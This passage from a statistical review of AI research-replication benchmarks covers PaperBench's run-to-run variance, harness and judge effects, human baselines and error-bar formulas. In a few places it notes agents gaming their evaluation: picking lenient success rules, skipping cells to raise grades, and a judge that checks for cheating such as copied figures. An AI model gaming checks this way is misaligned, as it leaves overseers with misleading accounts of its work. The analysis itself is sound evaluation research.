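The averages hide much larger changes on individual papers. One paper, labelled LBCS in the tables, presents a method for choosing a small subset of training data that is nearly as useful as the whole dataset. Claude scored 12.8%, 10.3% and 36.4% on it in three runs with identical settings. Other agents had similar swings:

| Model and harness | Subject of the paper | Three runs (%) |
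|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | Adapting language models without access to their internals | 13.5, 18.5, 0.0 |
| o1, BasicAgent | Adapting image models with a separate mask for each image | 44.8, 22.9, 9.8 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | Training neural networks to solve physics equations | 21.4, 0.0, 28.9 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | Statistical inference from simulations | 68.0, 54.2, 14.4 |

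These examples are among the most extreme. Across all 20 papers, the typical standard deviation among Claude's BasicAgent runs on the same paper was 6.6 points. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can replicate a particular paper.

Each paper makes up a twentieth of the benchmark score, so the 26-point swing on LBCS moves Claude's overall score by 1.3 points. A single paper can have a larger effect. With IterativeAgent, o3-mini averaged 10.4% on its first pass and 7.1% on its third, and the paper on inference from simulations accounts for about 80% of that drop. Starace and colleagues noticed the high variance and recommend that others run PaperBench several times.

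### Why 8,316 requirements do not replace more papers

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small number, but argue that the count can be misleading because the benchmark tests agents on thousands of requirements. These requirements make each paper's score more detailed, but they add much less information about how an agent would perform on other papers.

Claude's average scores on the 20 papers range from 5% to 41%. If we treat the papers as a sample of similar research, that spread gives the benchmark score a standard error of 2.0 points. If an agent had an independent 20% chance of meeting each of 8,316 equally weighted requirements, its score would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 8,316), or 0.4 points. With about 400 such requirements, the standard error would be 2.0 points.

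Requirements for the same paper are not independent because they depend on the same code. An agent that misunderstands the method may fail every requirement that builds on it, and a submission without the required script gets zero for all execution and result-match requirements. The paper on physics equations has 1,963 requirements, almost a quarter of the benchmark's total, and 1,815 of them check whether particular experiments ran. o1 scored 0.0% on this paper in its second run, which means it failed essentially all 1,963.

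The requirements are also spread unevenly across papers. Five papers contain 65% of them but contribute only 25% of the score, because every paper has equal weight, including the one with the fewest requirements (69). Splitting a rubric into more items would not add papers or change how much they differ in difficulty.

The standard error of 1.0 points covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same 20 papers. For a claim about how well Claude replicates papers of this kind, the standard error is 2.0 points. More runs on the same papers could reduce it to about 1.8 at best, because most of it comes from differences between papers.

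### A change of harness reversed the ranking

BasicAgent lets the model end a run when it judges the task finished. Starace and colleagues found in the logs that every model except Claude often stopped early, either because it judged the replication complete or because it hit a problem it could not solve. They built a second harness, IterativeAgent, that removes the option to stop and repeatedly prompts the model to take only the next step.

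Claude outscored o1 by 21.0% to 13.2% with BasicAgent, the main harness, but o1 led by 24.4% to 16.1% with IterativeAgent. PaperBench names Claude in its abstract as the best agent tested, which is true only with BasicAgent.

Unlike many of the harness comparisons on CORE-Bench, this one has repeated runs, and they confirm that the models' ranking reverses with the harness. In a paper-by-paper comparison, Claude led o1 by 6.6 points in BasicAgent and o1 led Claude by 8.3 points in IterativeAgent, each with a standard error of 2.0. Switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent helped o1 more than it helped Claude on 19 of the 20 papers.

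O1's improvement is more certain than Claude's decline. O1's average rose on all 20 papers. Claude's fell on 14 and rose on six, for an average drop of 3.7 points with a standard error of 1.7. The published figures suggest that Claude's decline is much more certain, since they show a drop of 4.9 points, about six times the standard error implied by their error bars.

The new harness kept o1 working, and o1 scored higher because it wrote more code that the judge accepted. Its score on code-development requirements rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, while its execution score went from 5.7% to 4.5% and its result-match score stayed at zero.

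IterativeAgent uses different prompts from BasicAgent and also removes the option to stop, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suit OpenAI's reasoning models better than Claude. They also suspect that Claude might beat o1's best score if BasicAgent lost its stop option and nothing else changed. Running both models with the old prompts and no way to stop would test this.

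With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 26.0% when given 36 hours, only 1.6 points higher than when given 12. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What the human baseline compares

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. One attempt ended after 24 hours, so the main comparison excludes that paper. On the remaining three, the human baseline was 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

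O1 scored higher at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score then mostly levelled off. The people started slowly and overtook it after about 24 hours, so which of them scores higher depends on the time limit.

The participants had the same papers and clarifications as the agents, and nearly the same instructions. Other conditions differed, mostly in the humans' favour:

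| Condition | People | o1 | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reported | Best of three attempts | Average of three runs | Favours people |
| Choice of paper | Papers they felt most confident about | All papers assigned | Favours people |
| Working time | 48 hours, spread over up to four weeks | 36 hours without a break | Favours people, probably slightly |
| AI assistants | ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and others allowed | Worked without a person | Raises the score above what people could do alone |
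| Hardware | A faster processor for some attempts | Standard processor | Favours people slightly |
| Attempts continued after the first week | Only the leading one | All runs completed | May lower the human score, if a slow starter would have won |
| Working method | Their own choice | One harness | Favours people if another harness suits o1 better |

Reporting only the best human attempt on each paper probably affects the comparison with o1 the most. Selecting o1's best 12-hour run on each of the 20 papers raises its average from 24.4% to 29.8%. A similar increase on the three papers that humans attempted would reduce the 14.8-point gap between humans and o1 to about nine points. The human average would be a better comparison, but there isn't one at 48 hours because two of the three participants on each paper had stopped by then.

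Three papers is also a small sample. The gap between Claude and o1 had a standard deviation of about nine points across papers. If the gap between people and o1 varied as much, its average over three papers would have a standard error of about five points. The reported lead would then be almost three standard errors, and the corrected lead slightly less than two. Given two days, experts with AI assistants probably did better than o1, but this experiment cannot establish by how much.

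The human baseline works better as a positive control. People met 72.4% of the code-development requirements, so most of that work was feasible and the judge could recognise it. They met only 20.4% of the execution requirements and 8.9% of the result-match requirements, so their attempts did not show that anyone could score highly on the rest of the rubric in the time available.

Letting participants use AI assistants is reasonable if the goal is to test whether an agent can replace a researcher who would normally use them. But the human score then rises as the assistants improve. Participants using today's models would probably score well above 41.4%, so that score is a baseline for researchers with the tools of early 2025.

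### Standards for human baselines

Published guidance recommends matching test conditions where possible and reporting the differences that remain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to compare AI systems with human cognitive abilities, recommends giving people and systems the same instructions, response format and tools. It also suggests testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That group suits a comparison with people in general, but a test of replicating machine-learning research needs specialists.

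*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, recommends reporting the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they could use. If the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI score, the report should justify the choice. Evaluators without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

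PaperBench meets most of these reporting requirements. Starace and colleagues describe the participants, their screening, their hardware and the use of AI assistants, and explain that they chose the best attempt to represent an expert. Readers can therefore work out how the comparison is biased. In the abstract, however, they say that models do not yet outperform the human baseline without mentioning that this compares a best attempt with an average.

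Many benchmarks give far less detail about their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 reported a numerical score for it, but only one stated a time limit for the participants. Without knowing the time limit in PaperBench, a reader could not tell whether to expect people to score higher or lower than o1.

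### PaperBench scores in 2026

Scores are now much higher than in the original experiments. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 93 on PaperBench, the highest in Alibaba's own comparison. The cloud provider immers.cloud lists it alongside GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.3.

Both sources call the test "PaperBench", which could mean either of two versions. Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code-development requirements. It skips running the submission, so agents don't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. With the same harness, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so a Code-Dev score is a poor substitute for a full one.

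A score of 93 exceeds the 2025 human baseline on either version of PaperBench, since people scored 41.4% on the full rubric and 72.4% on its code-development requirements. The human figures come from three papers and an older judge, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a lead of at least 20 points. On Code-Dev, 93 would mean that a judge read the code and accepted nearly all of it, while on the full test it would mean that most of the experiments had also run and produced the right results.

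Even two scores on the full test may not be comparable. PaperBench doesn't limit the agent's time or computing power, and its creators expected judges to improve, so evaluators need to report the time, computing power and judge they used. If Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol had each made a single pass through the test, and scores varied between runs as much as they did in 2025, the 2.5-point gap between them would be weak evidence of a difference. Scores near the maximum may vary less, but checking that would require repeated runs of these models.

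OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 includes PaperBench in its section on AI self-improvement, and the card for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex uses a ten-paper version called PaperBench-10. Halving the number of papers makes testing cheaper, but it multiplies the standard error for a claim about similar papers by √2, so Claude's standard error would rise from 2.0 points to 2.8.

### Measuring the judge's noise

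A newer study, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), measured the judge's noise separately. It introduced Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one figure removed and has an hour and part of a graphics processor to recreate the figure. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a smaller version that tests the same claim.

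The judge is GPT-5.5 running as a coding agent. It can inspect and rerun the submitted code for ten minutes, and it sees the original figure. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for every task. The judge scores five aspects of the work from 0 to 1, such as whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the agent cheated, and averages the scores.

To measure the noise, Falck and colleagues took 16 groups of eight runs and had the judge score every run eight times. Differences between scores for the same run can only come from the judge, while differences between the runs' average scores mostly reflect the quality of the work. If J is the variance of repeated scores for the same run, R is the real variance between runs, and m is the number of scores averaged for each run, then:

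judge's share of the variance = (J / m) / (J / m + R)

A simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task needed eight scores per run to reach the noise share that the judge with task-specific rubrics reached with three. Its noise was therefore about 8/3, or 2.7, times as large relative to the real differences between runs. Improving the judge's instructions may be a cheap way to reduce noise before paying for more runs.

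A consistent judge is not necessarily right. Falck and colleagues had experts with or working towards doctorates rank six runs on each of ten tasks, and measured agreement on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. On that scale, 0.66 means that two rankings put 83% of pairs in the same order:

| Rankings compared | Agreement | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
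| Simpler judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with human experts | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge with human experts | 0.15 | 58% |

The team chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. The evidence that the rubric judge reflects expert opinion better than the other judge is weak. When the two disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly more than half. The experts' agreement with each other was also limited, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with any one of them.

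The judge's preferences matter because Falck and colleagues used its scores both to train an agent, Faraday, and to compare it with others. Faraday is a small model, based on Qwen3.6-27B, that uses GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. With eight runs per task, it outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the 68 test tasks. Some of that lead could come from Faraday having learned what this judge scores highly.

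A check with human experts partly addresses this concern. The experts placed Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 blind rankings, but the team had selected runs in which the judge gave Faraday a lead of at least 0.2. The result supports the judge's verdict when its scores differ widely. Falck and colleagues note that it does not show that people prefer Faraday on average.

The study's best control is the untrained Qwen model, which ran in the same harness and with the same coding tool as Faraday. It was the weakest agent tested, so the training raised the judge's scores. Claude and GPT-5.5 ran in their developers' harnesses, so comparing them with Faraday compares complete systems and doesn't isolate the effect of training. The team also ran 24 rounds of automatic improvements to GPT-5.5's prompt, but these barely reduced Faraday's lead over it.

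Replica has more papers than PaperBench, but a single paper can supply up to 13 tasks. An agent that misunderstands a paper may fail several of its tasks, just as it may fail related requirements in a PaperBench rubric. Replica's error bars treat the tasks as independent, so they are probably too narrow for claims about how agents would perform on new papers.

Falck and colleagues also tested Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 on eight full-scale replications, with up to eight hours and eight processors each. Faraday scored higher on five. Each agent made only one attempt per task. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still score higher on at least five of the eight tasks 36% of the time.

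## Repeated runs in other replication studies

On PaperBench, an agent's score on a single paper often changed a lot between runs, while its average over 20 papers was much steadier. Other replication studies show the same pattern, but few include enough repeated runs to measure it well, and they use different grading scales. It is therefore hard to say whether PaperBench's spread is unusually large or small.

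### Social-science papers without the original code

Kohler and colleagues had agents re-implement the analyses in 48 economics and political science papers. Human checkers at the Institute for Replication had already confirmed that each paper's code reproduces its published results. The agents saw neither the code nor the paper. A language model first extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in the results tables. The agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote a program to fill in each table.

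Another program compared every filled cell with the published number. A cell got an A if it was within 2% of the published number, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. It got an E if it was further off or had the wrong sign, and an F if it was missing. Numbers close to zero had separate limits, because even a small difference can be a large percentage of them. Cell grades were averaged into table grades, and table grades into a grade for the paper.

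The seven pairings of model and harness differed widely. GPT-5.4 got the sign right for 91% of regression coefficients (the estimated effects in the tables) in the OpenCode harness, but only 75% in mini-SWE-agent. That was the weakest result, only seven points above the 68% that guessing "positive" every time would have achieved. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 also made more than twice as many tool calls as the other pairings and cost the most, and Kohler and colleagues note that part of its lead may reflect this larger budget.

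The test of variation between runs used 20 randomly chosen papers. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex each ran two more times on every paper. For more than 80% of tables, an agent's best and worst grades over the three runs were at most one letter apart.

Individual coefficients were much less stable. Kohler and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the same agent and divided the difference between each pair's estimates by the coefficient's standard error in the original study. Depending on the agent, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 standard errors, which puts one run's estimate outside the 95% confidence interval around the other's.

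Table grades can stay the same across runs even when coefficients vary, because the grades are coarse. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05, and two runs produce 0.42 and 0.58. Both are 16% off, so both earn a B, even though they differ from each other by 3.2 standard errors. Averaging many cells into one table grade hides more of the variation.

Units may explain some of the disagreement. Kohler and colleagues looked at coefficients that were far from the published values, and most of the errors seemed to come from mismatched units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the dataset. If one run converted the units and another did not, their coefficients would differ by a factor of 100 even if the analyses were otherwise identical.

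### Is the noise smaller than the gaps between agents?

Grades probably vary more between different agents than between repeated runs of one agent. Depending on the pair of agents compared, the two agents' work received the same grade on 33% to 55% of papers and grades within one letter on 68% to 87%. Three runs of one agent stayed within one letter on more than 80% of tables, which is near the top of the 68% to 87% range. The repeated-run test was also stricter, because a table has fewer numbers to average than a paper, and three runs have more chance to differ than two.

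Some of the disagreement between agents is also noise, since each agent's result came from a single run. Kohler and colleagues chart the spread between runs for whole papers but don't summarise it in a number. When they replaced the structured description of the methods with looser prose for ten papers, grades fell by about a third of a letter on average, which was within that spread. A lead of a third of a letter on one paper is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

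It is unclear from the published figures whether the gaps in overall scores are real. The three best agents got the sign right for 85% to 91% of coefficients, but the spread across repeated runs is reported for coefficients, tables and papers, not for each agent's overall percentage. That percentage should vary less between runs than a single coefficient does, although one wrong choice about the data can change every coefficient in a table.

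Missing results complicate the comparison further. Claude Code filled in 90% of the cells it had to complete, while the open-weight model GLM-5 in OpenCode filled in 66%. The main grades leave out missing cells, so an agent can raise its grade by skipping numbers it would get wrong. When Kohler and colleagues counted missing results as failures, a different agent came first on whole papers. Their figures for the stability of table grades also leave out F grades, so a table that an agent completed in two runs and missed entirely in the third could still look stable. On PaperBench, a run that produced nothing scored zero, which added to the measured spread.

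### What a fixed grading rule can and cannot remove

The grading program is deterministic, so two runs can receive different grades only if the numbers in their submitted tables differ. PaperBench uses a language-model judge, which could give different scores to identical work.

A fixed rule does not remove the agent's own variation. Social-science papers often omit details that an agent needs, so it has to guess. In one dataset, the code 200 identified Democrats, but the paper did not say so. Claude Code assumed the code was 100 and earned a C for the table, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode assumed 200 and earned a B. Two runs of the same agent could also make different guesses. Kohler and colleagues reran their full pipeline, so the step that extracts the methods may add variation too.

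A fixed rule also doesn't guarantee a correct grade. If the program misreads a unit, it will make the same mistake every time, so repeated runs cannot reveal the error.

Kohler and colleagues used language models to judge why an agent's table differed from the original, and the results depended on which model was used. Of the same 334 discrepancies, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45%. They attributed most of the rest to vague papers, missing data or the extraction step. In 78% of cases, the two models agreed on whether the agent was at fault.

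Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In ReplicatorBench, where agents test published claims on new data, Nguyen and colleagues scored most of the agents' work with GPT-4o, then scored the same work again with GPT-5. On interpreting the results of a replication, o3 led GPT-5 by 94.5 to 91.3 with GPT-4o as the judge, but GPT-5 led o3 by 77.4 to 72.1 with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 may have been biased towards its own work. On a sample of 128 items, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human evaluators' scores, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5's, which is a weak reason to prefer GPT-4o's ranking.

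### When each run chooses its own targets

Some studies let the agent decide what counts as replicating a paper. In the workflow from *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), the agent lists a paper's computational claims as targets, chooses a rule for accepting each one, and then tries to meet them all. Automatic checks reject a target if, for example, the agent copied a figure from the paper or has no record of the run that produced its result. Hans and Bilionis ran GPT-5.4 in Codex three times on each of four papers, without access to the papers' original code.

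All 12 runs finished with every target met, 158 out of 158. This perfect score hides large differences in what the runs set out to do:

| Subject of the paper | Targets in the three runs | Claims judged by the same type of rule in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling physical systems with uncertainty | 8, 8, 25 | 8 of 11 |
| Solving physics equations with neural networks | 8, 8, 8 | 4 of 8 |
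| Discovering physics equations with neural networks | 9, 9, 15 | 5 of 11 |
| Discovering equations with few terms | 20, 20, 20 | 19 of 20 |

The run with 25 targets counted the panels of a composite figure separately, and the run with 15 added claims from an appendix. These choices change the denominator of the score. An agent that missed one target would score 87.5% with a list of eight and 96% with a list of 25 for the same work. But if it failed to reproduce the composite figure, it could lose many more points with the longer list.

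The standard of success also varied between runs. For the same claim, the agent might require a number to fall within a tolerance in one run, but only the same pattern as the original in another. It had to record its rule before judging the result, so it could not relax the rule after a failure, but it could still choose a lenient one at the start.

Hans and Bilionis therefore made a second assessment that applied the same limits to every run. They identified 13 claims with a numerical error that they could compare across runs, which gave 39 results. Of these, 37 were within the limits. The other two had passed under the agent's own rules. One, a solution to the Schrödinger equation, had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%. The other, an estimated coefficient in a fluid-flow equation, was off by 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

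The 10% limit was lenient. The original paper reports coefficient errors below 5% for data without noise. In the three runs, the error in one such coefficient was 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, so the first would have failed a 5% limit. The largest error was about 500 times the smallest, a difference that the pass-or-fail result does not show.

The amount of work varied too. On the paper about solving equations, one run recorded 71 code executions, while each of the others recorded 12. Hans and Bilionis did not run the agent without their workflow, so they say the study cannot measure how much the workflow helps. The study does show why a comparison needs a common list of claims and common rules for accepting them, both of which PaperBench's fixed rubrics provide.

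### An unclear error bar in ReplicationBench

ReplicationBench, the astrophysics benchmark by Ye and colleagues, has a fixed set of 111 tasks from 20 papers. In each task, the agent submits numbers, and a program accepts them if they fall within tolerances set with the papers' authors. Ye and colleagues tested seven models in the same simple harness and allowed up to six hours for each attempt at a paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score, 22%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 19% and GPT-5 at 18%.

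The paper describes three attempts per target paper in its text, but averages of six in its results tables. The meaning of the error figures is also unclear, because they are labeled standard deviations in a column heading and bootstrap errors, which are estimated by repeatedly resampling the data, in a caption. The caption does not specify whether the resampling covered papers, runs or both.

The difference affects the comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, whose error figures are 3 and 2 points. If these are standard errors of the averages, the four-point gap is only 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. If they are standard deviations of single benchmark runs, the gap between six-run averages is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would be fairly strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 did better on these papers. With three runs, the ratio would be 1.9.

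ReplicationBench's spread is close to PaperBench's on either reading. Claude's PaperBench score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between single passes, and a standard error of 2.0 points when used to estimate its score on similar papers. ReplicationBench's figures are 2 or 3 points, depending on the model. PaperBench's spread is therefore probably not unusual for a benchmark with 20 papers, although the two benchmarks award credit differently.

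Success on individual tasks was also inconsistent. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 22% to 39% when Ye and colleagues counted only its best attempts. They conclude that the models can do many of the tasks, but not reliably.

ReplicationBench includes a useful version of the do-nothing baseline. Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code and made the models guess every answer, with ten attempts at each paper. With extended reasoning turned on, o4-mini scored 8.0% without code and 14% with it. GPT-5 scored 1.8% without code and 18% with it. The researchers do not consider the guessing scores a concern, since all were below 9%. But o4-mini's guessing score was more than half its score with code, so its 14% is weaker evidence of research skill than GPT-5's 18%.

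### Single runs in ReplicatorBench

ReplicatorBench covers 39 papers and divides the work into 3,128 graded items, which include extracting facts from the paper, planning the analysis, running it and interpreting the result. Nguyen and colleagues report no repeated runs. The error bars on some of their charts are 95% confidence intervals of the mean. Without repeats, these intervals can only describe how much scores differ across papers or items, not whether an agent would get the same score again.

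The agent's final verdict on each claim is the easiest result to interpret. In the main experiment, where agents received the new data and the human team's code, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 claims, o3 on 26, and GPT-5-mini on 19. An agent that always answers "yes" would have agreed on 20. The gap between GPT-5 and o3 is weak evidence that GPT-5 is better. If GPT-5 was right on every claim that o3 got right, the two differed on only four claims, and equally good models would still have a one in eight chance of a split where the same model is right on all four. If they differed on more claims, the evidence would be weaker still.

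The human baseline covers only the first stage, extracting information from the paper. Three people did this independently, and the judge compared each person's answers with those of the other two. The three averaged 71.3 out of 100, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 63.7. This comparison doesn't show whether people would run or interpret the replications better than the agents. The judge compared the agents' plans and interpretations with the human teams' documents, but used only the agents' logs, with no human reference, to grade how they ran the analysis.

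### A human control group in the same experiment

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams in three groups, and the teams tried to reproduce published results in the social sciences. Human-only teams worked without AI, AI-assisted teams could use it as an assistant, and AI-led teams gave an AI only minimal guidance.

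Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and experience. PaperBench's human baseline did not use it. Brodeur and colleagues' human-only teams are also a concurrent control, because all three groups belong to the same experiment.

Brodeur and colleagues found that human-only teams reproduced results about as often as AI-assisted teams, but detected significantly more major errors than either AI-assisted or AI-led teams. AI-assisted teams detected 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams. AI-led teams were also the weakest at proposing and carrying out robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under other reasonable analysis choices.

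The published version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), reports a 37% success rate for reproduction by AI alone. It concludes that AI assistance had no measurable advantage, but that AI working alone could be useful where nobody has the time or money for a human check.

The experiment detected other differences, so its finding of no advantage is some evidence, but it could still have missed a modest benefit from AI assistance. Members of a team share one outcome, so the number of independent results is closer to the 103 teams than to the 288 participants. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 34 teams, and a success rate of 37% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points.

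The experiment compares ways of working, and its results depend on the AI tools the teams had. Testing whether newer AI changes the results would require running new human-only teams alongside the teams that use it.

### What each study can compare

The table sets these designs beside PaperBench's:

| Study | Papers and scored items | Repeats | Uncertainty reported | Baseline | Can compare | Cannot compare |
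|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 20 papers, 8,316 requirements | Usually 3 runs per paper | Standard error across runs | Best human attempts on 3 papers | Models in the same harness | A typical expert with a typical agent run |
| Social-science re-implementation | 48 papers, 222 tables | 1 run per paper, but 3 for two agents on 20 papers | Spread of coefficients and grades between runs | Guessing that every coefficient is positive | Complete agents with large gaps between them | Agents with similar scores, or agents on equal budgets |
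| Scientific machine learning | 4 papers, 8 to 25 targets per run | 3 runs per paper | 95% credible intervals from statistical models | None | Repeated runs of one agent | The workflow with an ordinary prompt |
| ReplicationBench | 20 papers, 111 tasks | 3 or 6 runs per paper | Bootstrap error or standard deviation | Guessing without running code | Models with large gaps between them | The leading models with one another |
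| ReplicatorBench | 39 papers, 3,128 items | None reported | 95% confidence intervals in some charts | People, for extracting information only | Models and people at extracting information | Models with similar scores, or agents and people at replication |
| Human and AI teams | 103 teams | Many teams per group | Significance tests | Randomly assigned human-only teams | Working with AI, without it, or mostly through it | One AI model with another |

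None of the agent benchmarks had people complete the same tasks under the same rules as the agents. The team experiment did, but it cannot isolate how much an AI agent's work varies from run to run, because each team's result depends on both its members' skill and the AI's performance.

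## How many runs and tasks a comparison needs

Most of these replication studies gave each agent one to six attempts at a task. Whether that is enough depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect, and on whether they are asking about the benchmark's own tasks or about similar work in general.

### These tasks, or tasks like these

Enough repeated runs on PaperBench will show which of two agents is better at replicating its 20 papers. Finding out which is better at replicating machine-learning papers in general requires more papers.

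*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no run-to-run variance. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second is certainly better on those 100 questions, but the score of a model that gets half of all such questions right will vary by about five from one set of 100 to the next, so new questions could easily reverse the order.

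Wang calls the variation between repeated answers to the same question "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". Only prediction noise matters when people care about a specific list of questions, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of famous open problems. Replication benchmarks are rarely like this. A laboratory that uses PaperBench in a safety decision wants to know about research beyond the benchmark's 20 papers, so data noise matters too.

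### What runs and tasks each contribute

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. If an agent attempts each of N tasks K times, then:

variance of the benchmark score = (B + W / K) / N

B is the variance of the agent's true average score across tasks. W is the run-to-run variance on a single task, averaged over the tasks. For pass-or-fail tasks, W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of passing a given task. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. If the claim covers only these N tasks, the B term is omitted and the variance is W / (K × N).

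More runs per task reduce only the W term, while more tasks reduce both. Miller works through a case in which the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 1, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run per task, 4.1 for two and 3.5 for four. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 2.9. With 200 runs in total, two runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error of 4.1 points, but one run on each of 200 tasks gives 3.5.

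Lowering the model's temperature is a poor substitute for more runs. In the same example, on a true-or-false test, a model at temperature 0 would get each question either always right or always wrong. That removes W but triples B from 1/12 to 1/4, so a single run is no more precise and repeated runs no longer help. Wang saw this trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from repeated answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

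### Comparing agents task by task

In a paired comparison, researchers subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task and then average the differences. For agents 1 and 2, Miller's formula becomes:

variance of the difference = (D + W₁ / K₁ + W₂ / K₂) / N

D is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' true scores. It equals B₁ + B₂ − 2C, where C is the covariance of those scores. C is high when both agents do well on the same tasks. An unpaired comparison leaves out C, so it counts differences in task difficulty twice, once in B₁ and once in B₂.

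In PaperBench's run tables, the average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the BasicAgent harness have a correlation of about 0.45 across the 20 papers. Pairing the scores by paper therefore reduces the standard error of the models' 6.6-point difference from 2.6 points to 2.0. An unpaired comparison would need about 36 papers to be as precise.

Pairing and repeated runs work best together, because each removes a different part of the noise. Wang estimates how large a gap must be to reach significance on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With unpaired single runs, the gap must be 11 points. Either pairing or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

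Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after pairing, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. The same is true on PaperBench, where prediction noise (W) is about 43 squared percentage points for Claude and 53 for o1, while data noise (D) is about 45. More than two-thirds of the variance in a single-run comparison therefore comes from the runs. Wang's data come only from tests marked right or wrong, and the analysis does not account for correlations between related questions.

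Wang's rule of thumb for two models with similar scores and one run per task is that the standard error of the paired difference is about √[p(1 − p) / N], where p is the average score and N is the number of tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with scores near 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a lead would have to reach about 4.4 points to be significant.

For pass-or-fail tasks, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. Suppose one agent leads by six tasks out of 100. If the agents differ on only six tasks and the leader passes all six, equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven 3% of the time. If they differ on 30 tasks and split them 18 to 12, the figure is 36%. Overall scores don't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to publish results for each task.

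Pairing works only if both agents receive the same task in the same state. The guide describes a planned experiment in which one arm gave the agent an altered code repository and the other gave it the original. Because the repositories differed, subtracting the scores would not have removed the effect of task difficulty, even though the tasks had the same names.

### Tasks that share a source

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, which is often untrue of replication benchmarks that take several tasks from each paper. Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

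clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1 / N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on tasks i and j, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks from the same source. If an agent tends to do well on all of a source's tasks or badly on all of them, the products are mostly positive and the clustered error grows. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger than the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

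A simpler formula helps with planning. If each source supplies V tasks, and ρ is the correlation between scores on tasks from the same source, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (V − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. ReplicationBench averages between five and six tasks per paper. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be about 2.4, and its 111 tasks would give about as much precision as 47 independent ones.

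Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions against real results. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, creates school mathematics problems by changing the details in a set of templates. A small open model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each.

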